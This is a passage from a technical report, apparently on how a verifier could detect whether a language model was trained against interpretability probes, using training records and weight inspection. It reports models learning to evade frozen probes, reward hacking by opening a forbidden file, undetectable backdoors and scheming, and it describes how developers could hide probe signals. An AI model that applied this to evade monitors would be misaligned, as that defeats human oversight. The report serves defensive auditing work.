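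The researchers taught each behaviour with seven training methods. These included imitating sample answers, training on documents that contained the behaviour, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. This kept any one model from being easier to examine just because its behaviour was stronger.

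The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to read. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the base model and the inspection technique. Models were often among the hardest to read when the researchers had worked the behaviour into OLMo's original preference data, which is closer to how a real model might acquire it. Changing only the source of the training data also made a large difference, but shuffling its order made little difference.

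Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of ordinary and special data, and found less consistent effects from mixing than Minder and colleagues had. In eight comparisons with one inspection technique, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four. A verifier therefore can't assume that mixing in ordinary data always makes training harder to detect.

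The researchers also trained 96 models on the outputs of models with these behaviours. An examiner then questioned activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The examiner identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's outputs. A developer that trains a model on transcripts from an affected earlier model may therefore pass on a behaviour while making it harder to find.

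The result affects how much a verifier should conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and its method never raises false alarms. If the method finds such behaviours 41.1% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.589 / 1.589, or 37%. If it finds them 16.3% of the time, the chance is still 46%. For a real model, the verifier wouldn't know which detection rate to use.

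The study tested small models with harmless behaviours, so its percentages may not apply to frontier models. But it is good evidence that a detection rate from one set of test models doesn't reliably apply to a model with a different training history.

### What was learned and how

Minder and colleagues say that their examiner identifies the "finetuning objective", by which they mean the content that the data taught, not the loss. The other studies don't identify an unknown loss either.

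| Study | Has the model changed? | What did it learn? | Which objective did the developer use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Yes, if a reference exists | Usually the broad subject | Not tested |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Yes, if a reference exists | Some behaviours, if the test inputs bring them out | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, with labelled answers from both versions | Not the aim of the main tests | Known in advance |
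| Huang and colleagues | Assumed | Rough shares of known domains | Assumed |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Assumed | Sometimes the behaviour | Known, but not something the examiner had to infer |

The experiment by Szablewski and colleagues shows why the training objective is hard to infer. Training with different losses produced the same behaviour equally strongly, and no loss left a consistently stronger or weaker trace than the others. An examiner who identified the preference for Italian food would still not know which loss had produced it.

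The same problem arises with probes used as training signals, because ordinary training on examples of refusals can also shift a model's activations for harmful requests. The verifier would also need comparison models with known training histories here.

### Changes that inspection can't find

Cryptography limits what inspection can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about a dishonest trainer under standard cryptographic assumptions.

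The first method works on any model, but only if the examiner can't see inside it. The trainer adds a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. An examiner without the key can't feasibly find an input that reveals the backdoor.

The second holds even if the examiner has the complete weights and training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, in which part of the model stays random and training adjusts only the rest. The trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and plant the backdoor only by tampering with the random numbers. No practical test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

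No inspection method can therefore be guaranteed to find every hidden change in every kind of model. But the second result concerns a change designed to be undetectable, and it doesn't cover the usual training of language models, which adjusts all the layers. Training against a probe is meant to change the model's activations on the inputs where the probe is applied, and the proof doesn't imply that such a change must be hidden. The backdoors that Zhong and Raghunathan studied came from ordinary fine-tuning, and their method often detected when the backdoors were used.

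The trainer in the second result also needs control over the random numbers. A verifier can remove most of that control by requiring the trainer to derive the numbers from a seed fixed before training, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues. Re-running the training afterwards would not be enough to expose the tampering, because a trainer who used the tampered numbers could supply a record that matches the weights.

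## Looking for signs of training against a probe

Training against a probe for deception should mainly change how the model represents deception. A verifier can therefore pick the concepts a developer is most likely to have targeted and test whether probes can still detect them. This requires labelled examples of each concept and access to the model's activations. A reference model and a probe fitted before the training in question also help.

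### The inspection procedure

1. The verifier collects texts with and without the concept, and sets some of them aside for testing.
2. It runs the same texts through the inspected model and the reference model, and saves the activations at every layer.
3. It applies the original probe, unchanged, to the inspected model.
4. It fits a new linear probe at the same layer and measures it on the test texts.
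5. It does the same with a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network.
6. It repeats these steps at other layers.
7. It takes the same measurements on the reference model and compares the results.

Both models have to be run on the same texts. If each were run on its own answers instead, a lower score for the inspected model might only mean that its answers were less harmful.

The choice of measure also matters, because a verifier who reports only the AUROC would overlook a change that shifts every score equally. In the toy example from the first section, the original probe gave the average harmful request 2.5 and the average harmless one −2.5. Suppose training lowered every score by 5, so that these averages became −2.5 and −7.5. With a cutoff at zero, the probe would miss most harmful requests. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it gets right in each group, would fall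 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But the requests would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUROC would stay the same.

With 250 test texts in each group, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a change of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

### Monitoring levels and mechanisms

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original probe the verifier has to replace. They also describe three ways a concept can escape a probe. The table shows which levels should still work in each case.

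| Level | What the verifier uses | Concept moved to another direction | Concept in a nonlinear code | Concept erased from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Fails if it moved far enough | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | New linear probe at the same layer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Nonlinear probe at the same layer | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Usually works | Often works | May work |
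| 5 | A different model that reads the text | Works if the text shows the concept | Works if the text shows the concept | Works if the text shows the concept |

Level 5 can still help someone monitor the model's behaviour, but it provides no information about the model's activations.

The toy example in the first section shows the first mechanism, a move to another direction. Training moved the average harmful request to (−3, 2), where the original probe no longer separated it from the average harmless one. The difference between the two averages turned by 90 degrees, from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). A new probe that reads along (−0.8, 0.6), with a constant of −1.1, gives the harmful average a score of 2.5 and the harmless average −2.5, so it separates them as well as the original probe did before training.

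Fel and colleagues explain such moves with a small linear model in which they block the direction that carries the concept. The concept is still useful for the task, so training starts to rebuild it in the directions that remain. If the model relied on the concept with strength β before the block, the first training step restores about

η · ‖Pw‖² · β

Here η is the step size, w is the set of weights that reads the layer, and Pw is the part of w that the block leaves in place. With η = 0.1, ‖Pw‖ = 1 and β = 2, the first step restores 0.2, or a tenth of what the block removed. This can happen without the model intending to hide the concept.

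The second mechanism is erasure, in which the layer stops representing the concept. The researchers observed it in an image classifier trained to tell land birds from waterbirds without relying on the background. With some penalties, images with land backgrounds ended up with nearly the same activations as images with water backgrounds, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart.

A concept can also persist in a nonlinear code. Suppose harmful requests have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmless ones (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But the product of the two activations is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one, so a nonlinear probe can tell them apart. Something similar happened when Fel and colleagues removed the difference between the group averages in a middle layer of the image classifier.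 The AUROC was 0.44 for the original probe and 0.59 for a new linear one, but above 0.98 for a nonlinear probe. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

They don't claim this list is complete. A concept might also spread over several layers or words, and a verifier would then need other probes to find it.

### The Countdown experiment

To see which probes keep working after reinforcement learning, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on a number game called Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only a range for the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the prompt forbids the model from opening it.

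A correct solution on attempt n earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. The model could get the full reward without opening the forbidden file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range, but opening the file was easier to learn. Without a penalty, the share of episodes in which the model opened it rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

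The researchers then subtracted a probe score from the reward. The probe read layer 19 and distinguished forbidden file access from permitted actions. They compared three versions:

- The reward route, with a probe that read the model in training.
- The reward route and the gradient route together, again with a probe that read the model in training.
- The reward route, with a probe that read a separate, frozen model.

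All three versions almost eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. A verifier could hardly have told from their behaviour in the game which version the developer had used.

The original probe was more informative. After 150 updates with the gradient route, its balanced accuracy on a fixed set of texts had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 in the other variants. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three runs.

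With the gradient route, the new probe's direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the original one, or a turn of about 58°. For the other models, the cosine was 0.65 to 0.75, or a turn of roughly 41° to 49°. So the concept's direction moved a long way in all of them, and the routes differed much more clearly in the original probe's accuracy than in the angle.

Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, so a general shift in the scores, as in the toy example, may have caused part of the fall to 0.57. The researchers' second experiment used AUROC, which such a shift doesn't affect.

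### The harmfulness experiment

The second experiment built on the set-up of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. It used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with most of its tendency to refuse already removed. Fel and colleagues trained both models to be less harmful, using 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts each, and tested the probes on 1,000 separate answers.

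With the gradient route, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was kept fixed or refitted after each update. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe was used only as a reward, the original probe also stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in models trained without a penalty for harm.

They repeated the training with many penalty strengths. The original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 in every gradient-route run, and between 0.81 and 0.86 in every run whose reward came from a frozen copy of the model. A cutoff of 0.78 would therefore have separated the two methods perfectly in this experiment.

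Another comparison gives more direct evidence that the gradient is the cause. The researchers started with a loss that used a frozen copy to evaluate the model's outputs, then added a probe penalty with a gradient through the model's own activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

The direction of the concept was again less informative. With the gradient route, it turned by up to 62° in Mistral and 58° in Llama. But it also turned by about 50° in Mistral when the reward came from a frozen copy, even though the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 there.

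The toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose training moves the average harmful request from (4, 3) to (−0.8, 6.6). The difference from the average harmless request is now (−1.8, 7.6), which is about 50° away from the old difference. But the original probe still gives the average harmful request a score of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 6.6 − 2.3 = 2.5, the same as before. The groups have moved further apart in a direction the probe doesn't measure, so the probe works as well as before.

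The original probes for other layers didn't help much. The penalty acted on layer 19, but the probes fitted to the base model lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient had also changed the earlier layers. After 400 updates of Mistral, the original probe's AUROC at layer 19 was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models trained without the penalty, so there was little sign of a nonlinear code.

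The gradient route also made the activations larger. The training program ignored any token whose activation norm (overall size) was more than twice the base model's median, and some tokens eventually passed this limit. The penalty could then look small partly because it no longer covered those tokens. When the reward came from a frozen copy, Llama's norms stayed within 3% of the base model's.

A verifier can measure norms without a probe or labelled texts, which makes them a convenient extra check, but the evidence for it is limited. The norms reported for the long gradient-route run are incomplete because the researchers tracked only tokens below the limit. Other kinds of training might also enlarge activations.

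The harmfulness experiment used one random seed per setting, so a verifier shouldn't rely on the exact figures. But the gap between the gradient and reward routes is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in two models and at many penalty strengths.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that models learned to evade frozen probes. The probe penalty fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

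The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The harmful answers fell below the cutoff, so the probe stopped flagging them, although the two groups were still separable. In Fel and colleagues' version, the AUROC fell as well, so the groups can't simply have moved together.

The direction of the updated probes turned by up to about 90° as the concept's representation moved, so a probe from before the training would probably have been little use on those models. New linear probes still worked, as the first section described for harmfulness. For dishonesty, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

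The researchers also fitted and tested new probes on several other datasets. The largest drop in AUROC was from 0.97 to 0.91, for a Mistral model trained against a group of 16 nonlinear probes. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, AUROC was already low before training, at 0.73, and was 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

A new probe can succeed merely by detecting particular words, because activations also carry information about the words in the text. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model replied with a harmless recipe for a "bomb dish", but a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

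A verifier can compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text to find out how much the probe detects beyond the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) made this comparison on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, also contain alarming words. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was as little as 0.03. If the verifier chooses texts that can be classified by their words alone, a new probe may work well even on a model that no longer represents the concept.

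### The gap between the original and the refitted probe

Together, these results suggest a test for the gradient route. If the original probe does much worse than a refitted one, training may have sent a gradient through a probe for that concept. The reward route can leave almost no gap. This test is an inference from the experiments, and neither paper tested whether the gap could reveal an unknown training history.

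The gradient route doesn't always leave a large gap between the original probe and a refitted one either. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) by adding a penalty to the loss and differentiating it through the activations. The original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new probe was still perfect. In the bird classifier, some penalties left the original probe almost perfect even though training could change all the weights. Other penalties made both probes fail, which also leaves no gap. The verifier should therefore compare the two probes with each other and compare each with its result on the reference model.

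There is also evidence that the reward route can move activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used probes to penalize cheating on programming tasks, with no gradient through the score. They then compared the probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, when the original model and the trained model read the same text. On average, the score was 0.24 lower for the trained model with a probe fitted on other kinds of data, and 0.32 lower with a probe fitted on earlier runs of the same task and used in new runs. When they repeated the runs that had supplied the second probe's data, this time using that probe, the score didn't change.

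The changes of −0.32 occurred even though the penalty had kept the model from learning to cheat, so its behaviour would not have revealed them. For the first probe, the shift was strongest at layer 22, which the probe read, weaker at layer 18, and absent at layer 9. A shift centred on one layer might therefore suggest where a training probe was located, but the damage was much more widespread in Fel and colleagues' gradient-route runs.

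These findings don't necessarily conflict with Fel and colleagues' results for the reward route. Wong and colleagues measured a change in the average score, which can be large even if the probe still ranks texts correctly. A verifier who suspects the reward route should therefore look at the scores themselves. This might reveal training against a probe that read the model being trained, but probably not against one that read a frozen copy. It might also miss a data filter, since Wong and colleagues found no shift when they dropped the answers a probe had flagged instead of penalizing them.

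Training with a reward from a frozen copy may eventually have visible effects on a model's responses. After long runs, Fel and colleagues' models responded to harmful prompts with lengthy moralizing or repeated refusals. They also answered only 40% and 58% of the harmless XSTest prompts. But ordinary safety training can also make a model overcautious, so such behavior is weak evidence that the developer used a probe.

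A developer can also deliberately train a model to escape its monitors, so normal probe results prove little if the verifier suspects deception.

### False alarms

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how a model represents a concept. Tsatsos fitted probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from the same base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

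The concept's direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on the second set of prompts. A verifier who treated a 20° turn as suspicious could therefore have accused developers who had done nothing unusual.

The stable AUROCs are encouraging for a test based on the original probe's performance, since a fall from 0.87 to 0.6 would stand out. Fel and colleagues' results also support such a test, because the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 to 0.87 when they made models less harmful with two methods that used only ratings of the text.

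But Tsatsos's eight successor models are a small sample. Even if none of them would have raised a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, by the sampling formula used for grader inputs. That formula also assumes independent cases, which these may not be, since each base model supplied two of the eight. Tsatsos also excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the ones he tried had barely changed from their base models. In the Countdown experiment, by contrast, the original probe's score fell from 0.98 to about 0.88 even without the gradient route. A verifier who raised the alarm at any drop of more than 0.05 would have flagged those models too.

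Unrelated concepts can serve as a control. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels that had nothing to do with safety, and in the reasoning models these turned about as far as the harmfulness direction. A verifier could also fit probes on the reference model for unrelated concepts, such as a text's topic or tense. If all the old probes get worse, general retraining is a likely explanation. If only the deception probe fails, the training probably affected deception in particular. But this could happen without training against a probe, for example if the developer trained the model on many examples of honest answers.

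### When the original probe is missing

A developer that secretly trained against a probe won't hand that probe over. If the verifier has a reference model, it can fit its own probe on that model and use that probe as the original.

This substitute doesn't have to match the developer's probe exactly. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe fitted on the base model failed even when the researchers had kept refitting the training probe, which made the two probes differ. But both probes were meant to detect the same concept, and the researchers knew which concept it was. A verifier who defines deception more broadly than the developer does might fit a probe that the training hardly affected.

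A verifier who doesn't know the concept has to test many. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 concepts is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. To reduce that chance, the verifier would need a stricter cutoff, which might miss weaker effects.

Without a reference model, the verifier can only fit new probes, and their success provides little evidence about how the model was trained, for the reasons given in the first section.

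The most reliable solution is for the developer to commit to its monitoring probes and an early checkpoint before the training in question. The verifier can then be sure that it has the original versions, and the developer cannot replace a probe that no longer works with a refitted one and call it the original.

### A blind test

In both Fel and colleagues' study and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the researchers knew how they had trained each model when they examined it. Only a blind test would show whether a verifier could infer the training history. Much of the material for one already exists, because the latter paper's code and checkpoints are public.

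1. The organizers collect the public checkpoints trained against harmfulness probes. From the same base models, they train others with the same probes as rewards, with rewards from a frozen copy, and with ordinary safety training. They also include fine-tuned models that had no safety training.
2. They use several random seeds for each method, and match the models as closely as possible for amount of training and harmfulness.
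3. They remove all names, shuffle the models, and publish a hash of the answer key.
4. The examiners receive the base models and a few labelled models for practice. They write down their rule before they see the others, for example to flag a model if the original probe's AUROC is at least 0.1 below the refitted probe's.
5. They apply the rule to the unlabelled models, and the organizers report the detection rate for each training method and the false alarm rate.

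Some groups of examiners should get the original probe, some only the base model, and some neither. Comparing their results would show how much a developer's cooperation helps. The practice models should come from a different base model than the test models, since a real verifier rarely has labelled examples from the model it is inspecting.

The organizers should include a group that can only chat with the models. The public checkpoints rarely refuse a harmful request openly, and often reinterpret it or produce garbled text. An examiner might recognize them by this unusual behaviour alone, but that wouldn't work on a model that behaved normally.

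To show with 95% confidence that the test's false alarm rate is below 5%, the examiners would have to judge 59 models trained without a probe and flag none of them. Training that many seems affordable if each model has 7 or 8 billion parameters and is trained for 50 updates.

The organizers should also vary the strength of the penalty and mix it with other training. The public checkpoints were trained to be less harmful using only the probe's signal. A developer who added a weak penalty to a long and varied training run might leave a much smaller gap, in which case a detection rate measured only on the public checkpoints would be too optimistic.

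## Combining records and inspection

A developer can hide a probe in a grader and leave little trace in the weights, or keep a penalty in the loss so small that a re-run doesn't reveal it. A verifier who has both the training record and the weights can catch some of these cases, partly because a finding in one can show where to look in the other.

### The joint procedure

The verifier and the developer have to agree on the procedure before training starts, because the developer must produce some of the evidence during the run.

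1. The developer commits to a hash of every checkpoint as training produces it, beginning with the starting weights. The verifier inspects only weights whose hash is in the record.
2. Before training, the verifier chooses the concepts, texts and probes, and writes down which results will count as a pass.
3. After training, the verifier audits the record. It reads grader inputs, runs swap tests, goes through the logged calls to probe services, and re-runs some random stretches.
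4. It applies the probes to committed checkpoints from the whole run, including the last.
5. It re-runs any stretch in which a probe's results change abruptly.
6. If a particular signal still looks suspicious and the budget allows it, someone trains a short branch from a committed checkpoint without that signal. The verifier compares the branch with the original run.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence on a language model. The closest work is SciCheck, in which Nguyen and colleagues combined re-running with a statistical check on small networks. This check compares figures logged for every batch, such as the size of the gradient, with those from a reference run by the verifier. It caught tampering with the gradients if the tampering was strong enough. But when the researchers fabricated runs and copied genuine statistics into them, none of the statistical detectors they tried could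 distinguish these runs from honest ones, and only re-running exposed them. Most of SciCheck's accuracy came from re-running, so a second kind of evidence doesn't always add much.

### Fixing the weights and the probes

Without matching hashes, a verifier might audit the honest record of one model, inspect the harmless weights of another, and find no problems, while the public uses a third model. Cankaya suggests that developers commit all checkpoints, and the training data used between them, to an independent body without revealing them.

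The verifier also has to check the deployed model. Developers often convert weights to a less precise number format before deployment, which changes the hash, so the record has to include the conversion program. The verifier can then repeat the conversion and compare the result with the deployed copy.

Before training, the verifier fits the probes on the committed starting weights and adds them to the record by publishing a hash of the probes, the test texts and the pass criteria. One criterion might be that at every committed checkpoint, the AUROC of the original probe is at most 0.1 below that of a refitted one. If the two sides chose the probes after training, the verifier could try forty concepts and report the worst result, and the developer could argue for whichever probe still worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the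 ones a company has picked.

### Following a probe through the run

The audit of the record covers the routes that inspection is bad at detecting, such as a reward from a frozen copy, a data filter, or the choice of one model out of ten. It can also guide the inspection. If an honesty grader called a service that nobody can identify, the verifier has reason to look harder at probes for honesty and deception. Probes the verifier adds at this point can provide leads, but they shouldn't decide whether the developer passes, because the verifier chose them after seeing some of the evidence.

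Inspecting only the final weights can show that a probe no longer works, but not when it stopped working. Suppose a run has six committed checkpoints, at which the original probe's AUROC is 0.88, 0.87, 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. A refitted probe stays at about 0.88 throughout. With 250 test texts in each group, the fall from 0.87 to 0.71 is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The verifier should therefore examine the training between the third and fourth checkpoints.

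Later training could also repair the damage. If the last AUROC had been 0.84 instead of 0.72, the final model would have met the criterion above, and only the intermediate checkpoints would have failed it.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training but not at the final checkpoint, either because training removed the tendency or because the model learned to hide it. Apollo is very uncertain, but thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training than at the end.

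Running the probes on many checkpoints takes little compute. Suppose the verifier has 500 texts of 500 tokens each and tests 100 checkpoints of a model with 405 billion weights. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the total is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is 14 chip-hours, plus the time to load the checkpoints.

A weak penalty spread evenly over the run would produce a slow decline rather than a sudden fall. The verifier would have to compare this decline with the decline in runs it has reason to trust.

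### Re-running the suspicious stretch

A verifier that re-runs random stretches of training may well miss the one that matters. A sudden change in a probe's readings shows which stretch to re-run. The verifier can also apply the probe to the weights that the re-run produces, which gives it more evidence than the distance between two sets of weights alone.

In the example, the saved checkpoint at the end of the stretch has an AUROC of 0.71. If the re-run gives 0.87, the declared steps don't explain the fall, and the developer must have done something else to the model. This comparison might work even when the two sets of weights differ by less than the tolerance, because a small change in the right direction can have a large effect on a probe. The verifier would first have to measure how much the AUROC varies between honest re-runs.

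If the re-run also gives 0.71 and ends at the saved weights, the logged steps caused the fall. A hidden term in the loss is unlikely if the verifier built the program from source code it had read. The cause must lie in what the re-run took from the log, so the verifier examines the rewards, labels and data from that stretch of training.

Apollo proposes something like this as a first step. The developer and an outside evaluator pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and the developer shares only the training data from between them. This gives the evaluator the data from the most informative part of the run.

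### Training a branch without the signal

A re-run of the declared program leaves out any hidden term in the loss, so it already serves as a branch without that signal. A separate branch is useful for signals that a re-run would copy from the log, such as an unexplained part of a reward.

Suppose a grader's score includes a number from a service that the developer describes as a quality check. Someone trains six short branches from a committed checkpoint, three with this number and three without it, and keeps everything else the same. Each kind needs several branches because small differences in reinforcement learning change the model's outputs, which then change its later training. If the original probe's average score on deceptive texts falls by 0.28, 0.31 and 0.33 in the branches with the number, and changes by no more than 0.03 in those without it, the number is causing the fall. OpenAI's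 rerun for GPT-5.4 Instant followed the same logic, but measured monitorability instead of a probe's score.

Neither the training record nor the weights alone can show that training against a probe made the probe worse. An auditor with the record can see that a number returned by a service entered the reward, and an examiner with the weights can see that a probe got worse, but only a comparison of training branches connects the two. Even that comparison doesn't establish that the number came from a probe, because an ordinary reward for honest answers might have much the same effect. Someone has to read the service's code to find out.

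Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, especially for a signal with little influence. If weak pressure adds up in proportion, as Redwood Research assumed for chains of thought, a signal that accounts for 1% of the reward's standard deviation needs about 100 times as many episodes to have the same effect as one that accounts for all of it. A short branch might end long before the effect appeared. The verifier could add a branch that gives the suspected signal ten times as much weight, to test whether it has any effect.

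### A worked example with assumed numbers

The probabilities in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the evidence combines. Before seeing any evidence, the verifier assigns a 5% chance that the developer used the gradient route, 15% that it used the reward route, and 80% that it used neither.

A developer has a clean record with probability 0.3 if it used a signal and 0.95 if it didn't, since even honest records can contain gaps and errors. The inspection is clean with probability 0.1 after the gradient route, 0.7 after the reward route and 0.9 if the developer used neither. The gap between 0.1 and 0.7 reflects the experiments in which the original probe held up much better when no gradient passed through its score.

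To combine the results, the verifier multiplies the numbers in each row:

| What the developer did | Starting chance | Clean record | Clean inspection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient route | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |
| Reward route | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0315 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6840 |

The products add up to 0.717, and the two routes account for 0.033 of this. If both results are clean, the chance that the developer used a signal is 0.033 / 0.717, or 4.6%, down from 20% at the start. A clean record alone would have lowered it to 7.3%, and a clean inspection alone to 13.3%.

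The reward route accounts for about 95% of the remaining 4.6% chance. A clean result from another inspection, as good as the first and independent of it, would lower the chance to 3.5%. A clean result from another equally good and independent check of the record would lower it to 1.5%. More probes would mostly repeat what the verifier already knows about the gradient route, so it should put its remaining effort into checking the graders.

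Now suppose the developer is hiding the signal and can produce a clean record with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3. After two clean results, the chance that it used a signal is 12.6%. This is only slightly lower than the 13.3% from inspection alone, because a developer that used a signal is now almost as likely to have a clean record as one that didn't.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real developer. To estimate them, one team could hide a signal in a test run while another looks for it without knowing whether there is one. METR reports a related exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat the company's internal monitoring for misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses.

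### When one party controls both kinds of evidence

Multiplying the probabilities in a row assumes that, among developers that took the same route, those with a clean record are no more likely than the others to pass the inspection. This would be reasonable if all the failures were accidental. But the developer writes the record, trains the weights, and may also supply the reference model. If it is willing to tamper with one of these, it will probably tamper with the others.

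The effect can be large even if the average pass rates stay the same. Suppose a quarter of the developers that used a signal try to hide it. These hiders have a clean record 90% of the time and the others 10%, which averages 30%. Among developers that used the reward route, the hiders always pass the inspection and the others pass 60% of the time, which averages 70%. Among those that used the gradient route, the figures are 40% and 0%, which average 10%. The chance that a developer with two clean results used a signal is then 6.2%, rather than 4.6%. Hiders account for about 85% of that chance.

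In an extreme case, developers that used a signal might pass each check 90% of the time. Two clean results would then lower the chance that a developer had used the signal from 20% to only 19.1%.

A developer can pass both checks at once in several ways. It can pick a route that neither check detects well, such as a frozen copy behind a grader. It can also hand over a reference model that has already trained against the same probe, so the comparison shows no change. SciCheck's statistical check has the same problem, because the person whose run it tests also supplies the statistics.

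An honest developer can accidentally introduce the same error into both the records and the inspection. If an engineer mislabels a training branch, the verifier may receive both the wrong log and the wrong checkpoint. The two will match even though neither belongs to the released model.

The verifier can reduce the dependence by taking some choices away from the developer. It can randomly choose which stretches of training to rerun after the developer has committed to the record, use probes the developer hasn't seen, and rerun steps on computers the developer doesn't own. Interviews with staff can also help, since a false record that fools a verifier may not match what the engineers remember.

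### What to do with each result

The same assumed numbers give a chance for every combination of results. These chances apply to the developer in the original example, whose record is clean with probability 0.3 if it used a signal.

| Record | Inspection | Chance that a signal was used | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4.6% | Accept the claim for the routes checked, and spend any remaining effort on the graders |
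| Clean | Suspicious | 26% | Use unrelated concepts and comparison models to look for a false alarm, then re-run the stretch where the probe got worse |
| Suspicious | Clean | 68% | Trace the unexplained entry, run swap tests on the graders involved, and train a branch if doubts remain |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | 94% | Demand the missing evidence, stop relying on the affected probes, and train a branch to identify the signal |

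The figure is only 26% after a failed inspection because the verifier initially believed that 80% of such developers had used no signal, and one in ten of their models fails anyway. If the developer could produce a clean record 90% of the time, the figure would be 52%.

A clean inspection only slightly reduces the suspicion raised by a training record. Almost all of the 68% comes from the reward route, which the inspection misses 70% of the time.

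Cankaya discusses how parties to an agreement between rival countries should handle a failed check. A mismatched hash could be a sign of cheating, but a hardware fault or a bug in the testing software could also cause it. The check loses much of its power to deter if the developer can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system in advance to learn what false alarms look like, and to agree on steps in which the developer discloses more and more until the cause is clear.

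The two sides could adapt this to the claim about interpretability signals. If an inspection finds something suspicious, the developer might first supply the data from one stretch of training, then the grader code for that stretch, and finally the weights and computing time for a branch. The two sides should also agree on what happens if the developer refuses, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could stop just before the step that would expose it.

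### Who should hold the probes

The developer needs its own probes for monitoring, but the verifier should use different ones. A developer that has the verifier's probes can choose a checkpoint that passes them, or train the model a little more until the probes work again.

Even if the verifier keeps its probes secret, the developer can still train the model against a probe for the same concept. The harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that the verifier may still be able to detect this with its own probe.

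Keeping probes secret helps less as the verifier reports results, because a developer that retrains after every failed audit gradually optimizes the model against the hidden probes too. Apollo describes the same danger for chains of thought, when a developer adds nicer-looking reasoning to the data each time it sees something alarming. To limit the problem, the verifier could save some probes for the final audit and retire any probe whose results it has disclosed.

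The developer also needs some protection. If the verifier alone holds the probes, it could replace one after seeing the results, but the hash published before training would expose this. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends letting companies correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If a probe failed, the verifier would probably have to reveal the probe and its test texts so that the developer could check whether the texts showed the concept.

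### Cost and confidentiality

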